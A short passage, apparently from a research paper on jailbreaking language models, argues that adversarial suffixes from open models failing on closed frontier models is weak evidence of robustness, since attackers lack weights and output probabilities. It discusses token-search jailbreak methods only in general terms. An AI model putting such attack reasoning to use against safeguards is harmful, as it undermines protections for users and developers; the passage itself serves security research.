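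None of these studies ran a token search directly on a closed frontier model, where attackers lack the weights and often the output probabilities. If suffixes from open models rarely work on closed ones, the reason may be that lack of access rather than the closed model's resistance. Their failure would therefore be weak evidence of how the model would fare if an attacker obtained its weights.
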